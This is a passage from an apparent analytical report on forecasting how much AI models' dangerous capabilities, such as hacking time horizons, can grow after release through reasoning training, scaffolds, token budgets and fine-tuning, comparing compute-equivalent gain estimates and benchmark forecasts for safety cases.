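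The tenfold figure also includes the effect of longer thinking. Epoch AI compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking and attributed about half of the gain to training and half to the extra tokens. Compute-equivalent gains multiply, so each half is a factor of roughly 3. The training half also includes some effect of longer output, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor even with extended thinking turned off. A forecaster who applies the full factor of 10 and then adds an allowance for larger token budgets counts part of the gain twice.

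The benefit varied by task, and about a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI checked showed essentially no improvement. Scores barely moved on creative writing and on guessing where a photograph was taken, and rose most in fields such as mathematics, where software can check the answer. The tenfold estimate comes from mathematics and science questions, so it may be too high for a dangerous task whose result is hard to check.

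### Why it stopped being a cheap addition

Further training cost little at first. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models had until then used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* estimates that the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1, a model about as good as o1, cost around $1 million, or 20% of the cost of pretraining its base model.

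OpenAI released o3 four months after o1 and used ten times as much training compute for it, a figure that almost certainly refers to reasoning training. The table applies that growth rate to a model whose pretraining takes 100 units of compute and whose reasoning training starts at 1 unit.

| Months | Reasoning training | Total with pretraining | Rise in the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
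| 4 | 10 | 110 | 9% |
| 8 | 100 | 200 | 82% |
| 12 | 1,000 | 1,100 | 450% |

Increasing the compute for further training tenfold costs almost nothing at first, but repeating the increase soon costs several times as much as the whole model. Epoch AI therefore predicted in 2025 that this growth could not last much more than a year, and that it would slow to the growth rate of training compute in general, which was about fourfold a year at the time. Suitable problems for the model to practise on might also run short.

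The developer plans and pays for reasoning training on this scale before release, so a pre-training case should include it in the forecast of the release model. Few outsiders could repeat such training, whereas people usually think of a post-training enhancement as a cheap improvement that somebody adds to a finished model.

Older weights are different because an attacker can apply training methods developed after their release. The training that produced DeepSeek-R1 cost about $1 million, excluding failed experiments and staff, which is within the budget that Wallace and colleagues gave their attacker. Anyone writing a case in 2023 for an openly released model would have had to allow for a gain of perhaps tenfold from a method that no developer had yet brought to market. Anyone writing such a case today should state the largest training budget it covers, because above some amount the attacker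 is in effect building a new model.

### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether this kind of training gives a model new abilities or makes it use existing ones more reliably. Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training* argues mainly for the second view. It draws partly on the paper *LIMA*, which held that models gain nearly all their knowledge and abilities in pretraining, though Interconnects rejects the paper's view that later training is superficial. Interconnects also cites contrary evidence from *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, which found that post-training can teach new skills. *LIMA* used a small set of supervised examples, so it is weak evidence about large-scale reinforcement learning.

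Interconnects' main argument about reinforcement learning is that a few thousand problems can raise a model's mathematics score further than millions of supervised examples did. If so little material is enough, the model probably had the ability already. But the number of problems is a poor measure of the amount of training, because the model attempts each problem many times. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1 generated about 2 trillion tokens during its reinforcement learning, enough that it could well have learned something new.

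The distinction between teaching a model new skills and making its existing skills more reliable matters less on long tasks, because greater reliability alone can make the model much more dangerous. Suppose an attack has ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It completes the attack about once in 1,000 attempts, so a tester who makes ten attempts will almost certainly see none succeed. If training raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the attack about 60% of the time, even though it has learned no new step.

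The dispute affects what a tester can learn in advance. If training mostly makes existing abilities reliable, a tester can let today's model try each task hundreds of times and treat any success as a warning. If training creates new abilities, some later successes will come without that warning. Even on the reliability view, a rare success does not mean training will soon make success routine. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of the professional hacking exercises if it had 367 attempts at each, but their training hardly raised its score.

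### New checkpoints under the same name

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at some point in training. Developers may train a model further and keep its name, so anyone comparing results by name can mistake gains from that training for gains from better elicitation.

UK AISI's tests of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview show how a model's capabilities can increase after its first evaluation. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported a significant improvement on multi-step attacks. The model completed a 32-step attack on a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, according to Help Net Security's *Testing reveals Claude Mythos’s offensive capabilities and limits*. AISI later tested a newer checkpoint, which completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts and a second simulated attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

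Because the weights had changed, the comparison can't show that elicitation contributed anything. Someone who compared only the names would see the success rate double and might credit a better prompt or scaffold. Ten attempts are also very few. If the two checkpoints were equally good and had nine successes between them, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 37% of the time. The success on the second attack is better evidence that the newer checkpoint was stronger.

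The same confusion affected a public argument about whether Mythos Preview was better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* traces part of it to the two sides sometimes describing different versions of Mythos Preview, either an early internal checkpoint close to GPT-5.5 in hacking ability or a much stronger one from April.

An evaluator can avoid this by recording the exact checkpoint tested and rerunning the old one whenever the test setup changes. Users cannot produce the developer's next checkpoint, so an allowance for gains added by outsiders should not include improvements from it. The developer should test each new checkpoint before releasing it, even if the model's name stays the same.

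## Putting different gains into one unit

Suppose a new scaffold adds 8 points on a hacking test, a larger token budget makes a model's time horizon seven times as long, and fine-tuning adds 5 points on a biology test. A forecaster can't add these gains together, or even say which is the largest, because the tests use different scales. The compute-equivalent gain is an attempt to put them into one unit by converting each improvement into a multiple of training compute.

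Tom Davidson and three co-authors introduced the unit in Epoch AI's 2023 survey of enhancements. They chose training compute because more of it improves scores on most tests in a fairly regular way.

### From a score to a multiple of training compute

The calculation has four steps:

1. Measure the score *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the enhancement.
2. Measure the score *p\** of a model trained with the same compute, with the enhancement.
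3. Estimate *C′*, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to score *p\**.
4. Divide one by the other. The compute-equivalent gain is *C′/C*.

If a new prompt raises the score of a model trained with 10²⁴ operations from 40% to 50%, and a model without the prompt would need 5 × 10²⁴ operations to score 50%, the prompt's gain is a factor of 5 in training compute. The method assumes that developers trained all the models with the best balance of model size and data.

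The third step is the hard one, because nobody trains a new frontier model just to find *C′*. Epoch AI mostly looked for cases where a small model with the enhancement beat a larger one without it. For example, Toolformer is a small model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much training compute, on questions about facts, mathematics and dates, so the gain on those questions was more than 20. On other question-answering tests, the comparison showed only that the gain was more than 7. Toolformer also had a translation tool but was no better at translating, so the gain from one enhancement ranged from 1, meaning no improvement, to over 20.

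If no such pair exists, researchers can interpolate. Let *G* be the number of points that a model gains when training compute rises by a factor *F*, and *g* the number of points that the enhancement adds. If scores rise in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, then

compute-equivalent gain = *F*^(*g*/*G*)

*Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements* (Lifland, Becker and Campos) applies this method to majority voting, in which a model answers a question many times and submits its most common answer. On a set of mathematics problems, a model trained with 7 times as much compute scored 25 points higher, and majority voting added 9 points. If scores rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, those 9 points are equivalent to multiplying training compute by 7^(9/25), or about 2. On four other tests, the equivalent multiplier was about 1.4 to 2. The two models came from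 different families, LaMDA and PaLM, so some of the 25-point difference may have had causes other than compute.

The formula is much less reliable when an enhancement adds more points than the extra compute did. LATS is a scaffold that explores many sequences of actions, and on one question-answering test it scored 39 points more than the simpler ReAct scaffold. Going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, roughly a tenfold increase in compute, added only 15 points. The formula gives 10^(39/15), or about 400, but nobody had observed what 400 times as much compute would do. If the step to GPT-4 had added 20 points, the result would have been about 90.

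### What the 2023 survey found

Epoch AI's survey covers fourteen enhancements in detail. The table shows one or two from each category, with costs relative to the original model.

| Enhancement | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of each use |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tools:** Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
| **Tools:** WebGPT, a model fine-tuned to use a web browser | Over 13 on long-form questions | 0.01% | Unchanged |
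| **Prompts:** a few solved examples | Over 26 on one group of language tests, about 2 on some others | None | 5 to 50 times |
| **Prompts:** asking for step-by-step reasoning | Over 9 on many tests | None | 10 times |
| **Scaffold:** LATS | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| **Choosing among solutions:** a second model rates 100 candidates | Over 26 on mathematics | 0.05% | 200 times |
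| **Data:** fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific papers | About 5 on science, over 67 on mathematics | 10% | Unchanged |

Most of the gains exceeded 5, and many exceeded 20. The fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% of the original training, so far more people can afford an enhancement than a training run. This is why Epoch AI proposed a safety buffer in decisions about releasing models.

The survey ran no experiments and took its scores from other researchers' papers. It expresses little confidence in any single estimate but treats the estimates as informative as a group. The models are also old, mostly GPT-3, PaLM and others from that period. Developers now train models to reason in steps and use tools before releasing them, so a forecaster who multiplied a current model's compute by these gains would count abilities the model already has as new ones.

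Some of the gains also overlap with any allowance for larger token budgets. For example, rating 100 candidate answers makes each use of the model take 200 times as much compute.

Epoch AI estimated a smaller gain from step-by-step prompting when it used newer models. With PaLM models, the gain was about 9 on two mathematics tests. The largest PaLM was trained on too little data for its size, which made extra compute look less useful than it was and so inflated the gain. With newer models that probably did not have this flaw, the gain was between 1.2 and 2 on seven of eight tests. Most of these tests involved less mathematics, which explains some of the difference.

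### SaferAI's estimate of an annual rate

A forecaster cannot tell from a list of gains how quickly new ones arrive. Lifland, Becker and Campos tried to estimate that rate for SaferAI, an AI risk assessment organisation. They wanted to know how much more capable a model might become after its developer released the weights or a thief stole them. They dated about twenty enhancements published between 2020 and 2023, mostly from Epoch AI's survey, and estimated how the total had grown.

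Each gain was first adjusted to estimate its effect on an imaginary average task. An enhancement that helped with only one of five kinds of task, such as mathematics or coding, counted for about a fifth of its measured gain. WebGPT had a gain of roughly 20 on question answering and seemed somewhat useful for other kinds of task, so its adjusted gain was two fifths of 20, or 8.

Next they combined the enhancements within each category. When two did similar work, they raised the smaller gain to a power below 1 before multiplying. WebGPT had a gain of 8, and a system that retrieves relevant text had a gain of 2. Because the two overlapped heavily, their combined gain was 8 × 2^0.2, or about 9. Multiplying this by Toolformer's gain of 7, raised to the power 0.3, brought the total for tools to about 16.

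To combine the categories, Lifland and colleagues sorted the five totals from largest to smallest, *C*₀ to *C*₄, and chose a constant *M* between 0 and 1:

total gain = *C*₀ × *C*₁^*M* × *C*₂^(*M*²) × *C*₃^(*M*³) × *C*₄^(*M*⁴)

The largest category counts in full, and each smaller one counts for less than the one before. The total would be the largest category alone if *M* were 0, and the product of all five, about 860 million, if *M* were 1. The table shows how much each category multiplies the total for three values of *M* that the authors consider defensible.

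| Category | Its own total | *M* = 0.3 | *M* = 0.6 | *M* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 169 | 169 | 169 | 169 |
| Choosing among solutions | 161 | 4.6 | 21 | 58 |
| Prompts | 45 | 1.4 | 3.9 | 11 |
| Scaffolds | 44 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 6.9 |
| Tools | 16 | 1.02 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| **All five** | | **about 1,200** | **about 45,000** | **about 2.4 million** |

The choice of *M* changes the answer about 2,000-fold, and nobody had measured *M*. Lifland and colleagues chose 0.6 after weighing arguments on both sides and checking whether a few combinations gave results that looked sensible.

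The inputs also have problems. The running total for data rises from 30 to 134 at an enhancement with an exponent of 0, which should have left it unchanged, and the table lists nothing else that explains the jump. Without that jump, the data total would be about 38 instead of 169, and the overall gain at *M* = 0.6 would fall from about 45,000 to about 19,000. The calculation also includes LATS, which makes a model about 160 times as expensive to use, and the rating of 100 candidates, which makes it 200 times as expensive, although the intended limit was 100 times.

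With *M* at 0.6, the total grew by about one order of magnitude (tenfold) a year. Other values gave between 0.6 and 1.6 orders of magnitude, or roughly fourfold to fortyfold. Over two years, that range becomes 16-fold to 1,600-fold. The document says its authors "do not want readers to take this number too seriously" and describes the whole document as preparation for experiments.

They also named several errors in different directions. Researchers were using more inference compute on enhancements each year, so some of the apparent progress came only from the extra compute. But the list left out enhancements that the authors had not found or could not express in the unit. They guessed that these errors roughly cancelled out.

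Gains also can't continue at a steady rate indefinitely for one set of weights. Lifland and colleagues point out that no enhancement is likely to make GPT-2 as good as GPT-4 at competitive programming. The history they used covers many models, and each new generation gave researchers new room for improvement, so it could obscure how quickly the gains run out for any one model.

### Objections to the unit

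A large compute-equivalent gain can mean that the enhancement is very good or that extra training hardly helps. Suppose a new prompt adds 9 points on each of two tests. On the first, ten times as much training compute adds 18 points, so the prompt's gain is 10^(9/18), or about 3. On the second, ten times as much compute adds only 3 points, so the gain is 10^(9/3), or 1,000. A reviewer who saw only the two gains would think the second improvement was much more important, although both scores rose by the same amount.

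The calculation fails when a larger model does worse than a smaller one. This happened on the eighth test, a set of algebra questions, in Epoch AI's check of step-by-step prompting. The formula gave a gain of 0.05, which would mean that the prompt was harmful, even though the prompt raised the larger model's score by more than 10 points.

Published results are also a biased sample. Researchers tend to test a new method on tasks it suits, and they are more likely to compare it with a larger model if the method wins. Epoch AI added to this bias by normally keeping the highest gain when a test offered several valid comparisons. The gain from fine-tuning on scientific papers depended heavily on the task. It was about 5 on two of the four tests, but interpolation gave 67 on another and 1,700 on the fourth, and Epoch AI found some of the interpolated figures implausibly high.

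Overlap between enhancements is harder to assess because few papers report them both singly and together. The paper on AlphaCode, a programming model, is one exception. AlphaCode's developers started with a version that solved 6.7% of problems and added six improvements one at a time, which raised the rate to 12.2%. Three of the six lowered the score slightly, though differences that small may be noise.

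Better evidence comes from pretraining. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) changed one component of a small language model at a time and measured how much training compute each change saved. Multiplying the savings predicts a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain. This supports the suspicion that multiplying separate gains can overstate their combined effect, but a forecaster can't use the results to set *M* because the experiments did not cover prompts or scaffolds.

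Enhancements do not always overlap, however. Lifland and colleagues expected LATS to make ReAct redundant, since both organise a model's reasoning and actions. But on the one test with data, ReAct alone had a gain of about 4, LATS alone about 400, and the two together about 1,850, slightly more than the product of the separate gains. All three figures come from the kind of extrapolation that made the LATS estimate so uncertain, so a forecaster should treat them as a reason not to assume heavy overlap rather than as measurements.

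More training compute also can't provide every ability. A model without internet access cannot book a flight or break into a remote server however long its developer trains it, so a tool that connects it to the internet has no finite compute-equivalent gain on those tasks. Epoch AI therefore left out estimates for many scaffolds. The omission matters for safety cases because the missing enhancements are the ones that let a model do something new.

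Some scaffolds may give an advantage that training can only partly replace, even on tasks a model could attempt alone. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested this by training models to match scaffolded ones without a scaffold. Models of the same size did worse in every experiment, though larger models, longer reasoning and simpler scaffolds narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also argues mathematically, under an unproven assumption, that a model restricted to short reasoning cannot reproduce certain kinds of search. So compute can sometimes substitute for a scaffold, but the amount needed depends on the task and on how long the model may reason.

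Even a well-measured gain may not apply to the next model. Gundlach and colleagues found that the Transformer, the design behind current language models, needed about 8 times less compute than the older LSTM design to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a higher one. Gains from post-training enhancements may also vary with scale. Epoch AI found that larger models often benefit more from them, but Lifland and colleagues cite an OpenAI statement that GPT-4 gained less from fine-tuning than GPT-3.5 did.

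The choice of baseline can even determine whether there appears to be any progress. Gundlach and colleagues considered a series of increasingly large Transformers that all use the same efficient variant of the design. The gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at about 2. Anyone who quotes an annual rate for enhancements therefore needs to say which model it starts from. SaferAI's total starts from models that had not yet learned to follow instructions, so even if its rate was right for those years, it may be of little use for estimating improvements to a model that already reasons and uses tools.

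### Newer estimates

Research since 2023 has done little to fill this gap. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter by Anson Ho, collects estimates of how quickly better algorithms and data reduce the training compute needed for a given ability. For post-training, it lists only the 2023 survey, a figure of about 10 for reasoning training, and an informal estimate by Anthropic of threefold a year. Ho notes that Anthropic gave no reasoning for its number, and he thinks there is too little public data on post-training compute to estimate a reliable trend.

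*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses Anthropic's number anyway, treating it as a gain on top of progress in pretraining. It acknowledges that nearly all the enhancements behind such estimates date from 2022 and 2023.

Most of the other new work measures how much less training compute a new model needs to match an old one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* compares models that each set a record for the least training compute used to reach a given level of ability. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* (2025) reports experiments on a small version of GPT-2. Josephson measured only how well the model predicts text, left out prompting and fine-tuning, and called Epoch AI's figures for such techniques "potentially dated".

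| Source | What improves | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Enhancements to existing models, 2020–2023 | About 10 times a year (4 to 40) |
| Anthropic's informal estimate | Post-training enhancements | 3 times a year |
| Epoch AI, Ho's best guess | All training methods and data, including post-training | 10 times a year (2 to 50) |
| MIRI | Training compute needed to reach a given ability | About 60 times a year |
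| Gundlach and colleagues | Model designs and training methods, 2012–2023 | 2.1 times a year |
| Josephson | Three changes to the pretraining of a small model | 3.5 times in total |

A pre-training case concerns one set of weights, so only the first two rows come close to what it needs. Nobody can give a finished model a new design or better pretraining data, so applying MIRI's factor of 60 to released weights would greatly overstate the gains. For the same reason, Ho's tenfold rate does not confirm SaferAI's.

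Suppose each tenfold increase in training compute adds 10 points to a test score. The first two rows then imply that two years of post-training gains would add about 10 points at Anthropic's rate and 20 at SaferAI's central rate, or 12 to 32 with SaferAI's other values of *M*. If a planned model is forecast to score 15 points below the threshold, the case passes at Anthropic's rate and fails at SaferAI's central rate, and there is no good evidence for either rate.

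### Forecasting scores directly

Lifland and colleagues concluded from their own work that the unit has serious flaws, and they tentatively recommend that forecasters focus on raw performance. They propose choosing tests relevant to the danger in question, keeping the model fixed, and running it with many enhancements, singly and in combination. A developer could do this with a model from two years ago, using the best methods available at release, a year later and today. If the old model scores 30, 38 and 43 on a hacking test, it gained 8 points in the first year and 5 in the second. The developer can calculate these gains without using *M* or imagining an average task.

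Raw scores have problems too. A saturated test can't show further gains, and a gain in hacking may not carry over to biology. But a reviewer can see these limitations in the data, whereas a compute-equivalent gain combines the effects of the enhancement and of extra training in one number.

Converting a gain into compute changes a forecast only when the forecaster applies the resulting factor to a different test or model. On the same test and model, the curve that converts a nine-point gain into a factor of 2 also converts that factor back into nine points. Applying the factor elsewhere assumes that it stays the same there. This is risky, since Toolformer's gains ranged from a factor of 1 to over 20 across tests.

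The unit is still useful for rough comparisons of modest gains, where extra compute clearly improves the score and the interpolation covers a short distance. An evaluator with time to test only a few enhancements could start with those that have shown the largest gains on similar tasks for the least money.

Measuring gains in training compute also helps with rules based on it. Suppose a law requires a safety review for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and a cheap enhancement improves performance on a dangerous task as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would. A model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations would not need a review, but with the enhancement it could do that task as well as an unenhanced model at the legal limit. The smaller model would still be weaker at most other tasks, because an enhancement often helps with a narrow range of tasks while more training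 helps with nearly all of them.

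## Forecasting later gains for a model not yet trained

Tests of an old model, repeated over the years, show how much that model gained. To forecast the gains of a model that doesn't exist yet, the author of a pre-training case can take four steps:

1. Predict the score the model would get at release under a fixed, simple protocol, meaning the same tasks, scaffold and token budget that testers used on earlier models.
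2. Estimate how far the stated actor could raise that score by the end of the period.
3. Combine the two estimates, with their uncertainty, into a chance of reaching the threshold.
4. Try the method on past models, using only what people knew at the time, and compare the forecasts with the results.

The second step should include the effect of a larger token budget only if the protocol in the first step allows a small one.

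### Predicting the score under a simple protocol

AISI uses a protocol of this kind when it limits its cyber tests to a simple scaffold and 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% time horizon of 16 minutes under this protocol. Without the token limit, recent models succeed so often that AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

To track progress, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date. In November 2025 the curve implied that horizons doubled every 8 months, and in February 2026 it implied 4.7 months. The difference is large when a forecaster extends the curve by a year:

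- doubling every 8 months gives 2^(12/8), or growth of about 2.8 times;
- doubling every 4.7 months gives 2^(12/4.7), or about 5.9 times.

Three months of new data doubled the forecast for a year ahead. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends. AISI does not know whether these results are an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend, and it warns that the curve is not a prediction. A forecast based on the curve should allow for an error of at least a factor of two over a year.

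Forecasts of an overall horizon are also more reliable than forecasts about a single task. AISI found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10–30% of tasks, depending on the test suite, even though they did better overall.

### A two-step forecast for agents

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) forecast how well AI agents would do on three benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, Cybench (hacking exercises) and RE-Bench (research engineering in machine learning). They went from a model's release date to a general measure of its ability, and from that measure to a benchmark score:

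ability = *a* × release date + *b*

score = σ(*c* × ability + *d*), where σ(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−*x*))

The function σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so the predicted score rises slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again near the maximum. The researchers fitted the straight line only to models that were the best available when they came out, because they wanted to forecast the frontier. They fitted the S-curve to all their models because they assumed that ability and score are related in the same way for strong and weak models.

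They tried two measures of ability. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The other was the first principal component, a single number that captures as much as possible of the variation in models' scores across many benchmarks. They also tried predicting the score directly, without first estimating ability, and starting from training compute instead of the release date.

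To compare these six methods, they sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

| Starting from | Straight to the score | Through Elo | Through the principal component |
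|---|---|---|---|
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |

The real forecast used release date and Elo, the second-best combination, because developers rarely publish the training compute of frontier models, while nearly every public frontier model has an Elo rating.

An error of 9.5 points is fairly good, but the conditions were easier than those of a pre-training case. The backtest used six benchmarks that don't involve agents, and some of its test windows covered only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledge that they have little evidence about longer forecasts.

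### Low and high elicitation

The researchers made two versions of the forecast for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. For the low-elicitation version, they ran 17 models in the same simple scaffold, with two command shells, a file editor and a limit of 50 messages and 2 million tokens. For the high-elicitation version, they added the best results from public leaderboards.

Starace cites Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores on SWE-bench Verified of about 33% with this simple scaffold and 62.2% with the best public scaffold known to use the model. A forecaster can't just add the 29-point difference to the next model's score, because a model that already scores 80% has only 20 points left to gain. One alternative is to work with odds, the ratio of successes to failures. The better scaffold raised the odds from about 0.49 to 1.65, a factor of about 3.3. The same factor would take a model from 54% to about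 80%.

The high-elicitation curve combines the researchers' own runs with leaderboard entries. Nearly all of those entries used different scaffolds, some of them built specifically for the benchmark, so the curve doesn't cleanly measure how much scaffolds add.

The forecast was that agents would solve 90% of SWE-bench Verified around March 2026 with high elicitation and in January 2028 with low elicitation. Better elicitation was therefore equivalent to nearly two years of new models on this benchmark.

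On Cybench the gap was only about six months, from December 2026 to June 2027. Pimpale and colleagues think this is because far fewer people had worked on getting high scores on it. A small gap on a public benchmark can therefore mean that few people have tried to raise scores. A private test of a dangerous ability has no public effort to learn from, so the developer has to build several scaffolds itself to find out how much they add.

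### How the forecast for early 2026 turned out

Pimpale and colleagues forecast SWE-bench Verified scores for January 2026 of 54% with low elicitation and 87% with high elicitation (elsewhere the paper gives 55% and 85%). *Frontier Lag* cites a score of 80.8%, averaged over 25 trials, for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February 2026. That is about 6 points below the high forecast and 27 points above the low one. The score is a better test of the high forecast, because it is a published result from a strong setting. Testing the low forecast would require running the model in the original simple scaffold.

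The benchmark had serious faults. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of those, or about 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that had not been trained on the answers might be unable to score much above 84%. OpenAI also found that frontier models had been trained on some of the problems, which would push scores up.

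The forecast was roughly right but 6 points too high, and it is unclear whether the error came from the method or the benchmark. The researchers had thought the forecast might be too low, because their method ignored the new reasoning models and larger inference budgets.

The same comparison would be more useful on Cybench, because hacking is closer to what a safety case is about. The Cybench forecasts for January 2026 were 55% and 66%. But a correct forecast of the best agent's score would not confirm a forecast of later gains, because the best agent in 2026 uses a new model and its score combines progress in training with progress in elicitation. Testing progress in elicitation separately requires rerunning Claude 3.5 Sonnet with the methods of 2026.

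### Predicting gains from smaller or earlier models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, introduced the approach behind the principal component. They used public models instead of training their own, and condensed each model's benchmark scores into a few numbers, the first of which explained about 80% of the differences between models. Within one model family, ability rises steadily with the logarithm of training compute, and an S-curve then relates that ability to the score on a harder task.

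They also applied this to post-training enhancements such as step-by-step reasoning. They fitted one curve to scores without the technique and another to scores with it. The predicted gain is the distance between the curves at the planned model's level of ability. This is better than adding a fixed number of points, because the gain can grow or shrink as models improve.

Pimpale and colleagues point out that the method can't predict anything about an untrained model without benchmark results from the model's family. Within an existing family, a forecaster can predict from compute alone, but will then miss improvements in training methods and probably underestimate the score.

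Some abilities appear to jump. Small models do no better than guessing, larger ones suddenly succeed, and a curve fitted to the small models shows nothing coming. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuning makes the jump appear in weaker models. Their method works as follows:

1. Fine-tune several small models on the task, using different amounts of data.
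2. Find how capable a model has to be for the jump to appear with each amount. More data moves the jump to weaker models.
3. Fit a curve to these points and extend it to almost no data. This gives the level at which a model would succeed without fine-tuning.

On standard language benchmarks, the method could in some cases predict whether models trained with up to four times as much compute would have the ability. That range is too short if the next frontier model uses ten times as much. The developer also needs training examples for the dangerous task, which may be scarce or hazardous to collect. But the fine-tuned small models are useful evidence in themselves, because they show what abilities an attacker with fine-tuning access could get from a model before its ordinary version shows any sign of them.

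Later work tested how long such predictions last. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, estimated the score that almost no post-trained model exceeds at a given amount of pretraining compute. They used thousands of openly released models and fitted this curve:

attainable score = *y*₀ + *L* × σ(*a* + *b* × log₁₀ *C*)

*C* is the pretraining compute of the base model, *y*₀ is the lowest attainable score, and *L* is how far the score can rise above *y*₀. The researchers fitted the curve to models from one period so that 98% of models would fall on or below it, then checked it against models from the next period.

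On four of six benchmarks, the share of later models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics, later models kept scoring above the curve. When Zhang and colleagues tested 2,400 more models, some released as late as March 2026, the old curves still largely held, and mathematics was again the main exception. The limit in mathematics rose mostly for models with the most pretraining compute, which are the ones a frontier developer cares about.

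This is only somewhat encouraging for a forecaster who wants a stable upper limit. A two-point error can mean that 4% of models exceed the curve instead of 2%, and a dangerous model may be one of them. The checks between periods covered only amounts of compute that earlier models had already reached, and a planned frontier model will often use more. The benchmarks also tested only question answering and instruction following, so they provide little evidence about agents with tools and large budgets.

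The results show that later gains are likely to be large in mathematics and instruction following, where base models were far below the estimated limit, and smaller on tests of knowledge, where they were already close to it. Between the start and end of the data, the estimated limit for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% on the mathematics benchmark and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, a broad test that relies more on knowledge. These increases include newly pretrained models of the same size, so they overstate how much anyone could have improved the older models.

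### Why academic scores make poor inputs

*Frontier Lag* gives forecasters strong reasons not to use published studies to fill in missing scores. It identified 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and ranked the models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale and sets GPT-5 at 150.

The median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the frontier when the researchers tested it. For comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 are 7.9 points apart. However, most papers do not give a test date, so the audit generally used an assumed date of 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers that gave a usable date, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the size of the gap is much less certain than its existence.

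The audit estimates the gap grows by about 4 points a year. A trend fitted to academic scores would therefore start too low and rise too slowly. After two years it would be about 8 points further behind, roughly the difference between those two Claude models.

The papers rarely describe how the researchers tested the models, so a forecaster who corrects for the models' age still can't tell how much later gain to add. Among papers with readable full text that covered reasoning models, 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. Among papers on models that can use tools, 5.6% reported whether the models had access to any. Only 36 of 3,052 papers disclosed every setting that applied.

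*Frontier Lag* illustrates how far weak settings could reduce a score. It starts from Opus 4.6's 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified and makes the setup worse in nine steps, until the score is 9.9%. Six of the steps are estimates, and the three measured ones also involve a change of model, so the total drop is not a measured elicitation gap. A forecaster should use scores from one evaluator with a known protocol or, better, rerun the older models.

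### A worked example

Suppose a policy sets its threshold at an 80% time horizon of 8 hours on hacking tasks. The actor is well funded and misuses a hosted model. They can use 50 million tokens on each task and buy fine-tuning from the developer. The period ends seven months after release.

The developer forecasts a horizon of 1 hour, with a 90% range of 0.5 to 2 hours, under the simple protocol with 2.5 million tokens. On this forecast alone, the model looks very safe. The developer then lists what the actor could add by the end of the period. Every number in the example is invented except the sevenfold effect of the larger budget, which AISI measured on current frontier models.

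| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| 50 million tokens instead of 2.5 million | 7 |
| A better scaffold | 1.5 |
| Fine-tuning | 1.3 |

**Combining the gains.** Multiplying the three factors gives 13.65, which is probably too high because the gains overlap. For example, a better scaffold may work partly by helping the model use a large budget well. Lifland and colleagues' overlap formula, with *M* at 0.6, gives 7 × 1.5^0.6 × 1.3^0.36, or 9.8. The developer rounds this to 10 and sets a 90% range of 4 to 25, because both the factors and the overlap are uncertain.

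**Finding the middle forecast.** One hour multiplied by 10 is 10 hours, which is already above the threshold.

**Combining the uncertainty.** Both ranges are symmetrical when expressed as factors. The first forecast could be off by a factor of 2 either way, and the gain by a factor of 2.5. If the two errors are independent, the developer can convert the factors to logarithms and combine them like the sides of a right-angled triangle:

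√((log₁₀ 2)² + (log₁₀ 2.5)²) = √(0.301² + 0.398²) = 0.499

A base-10 logarithm of 0.499 corresponds to a factor of about 3.2, so the 90% range for the final horizon is about 3.2 to 32 hours.

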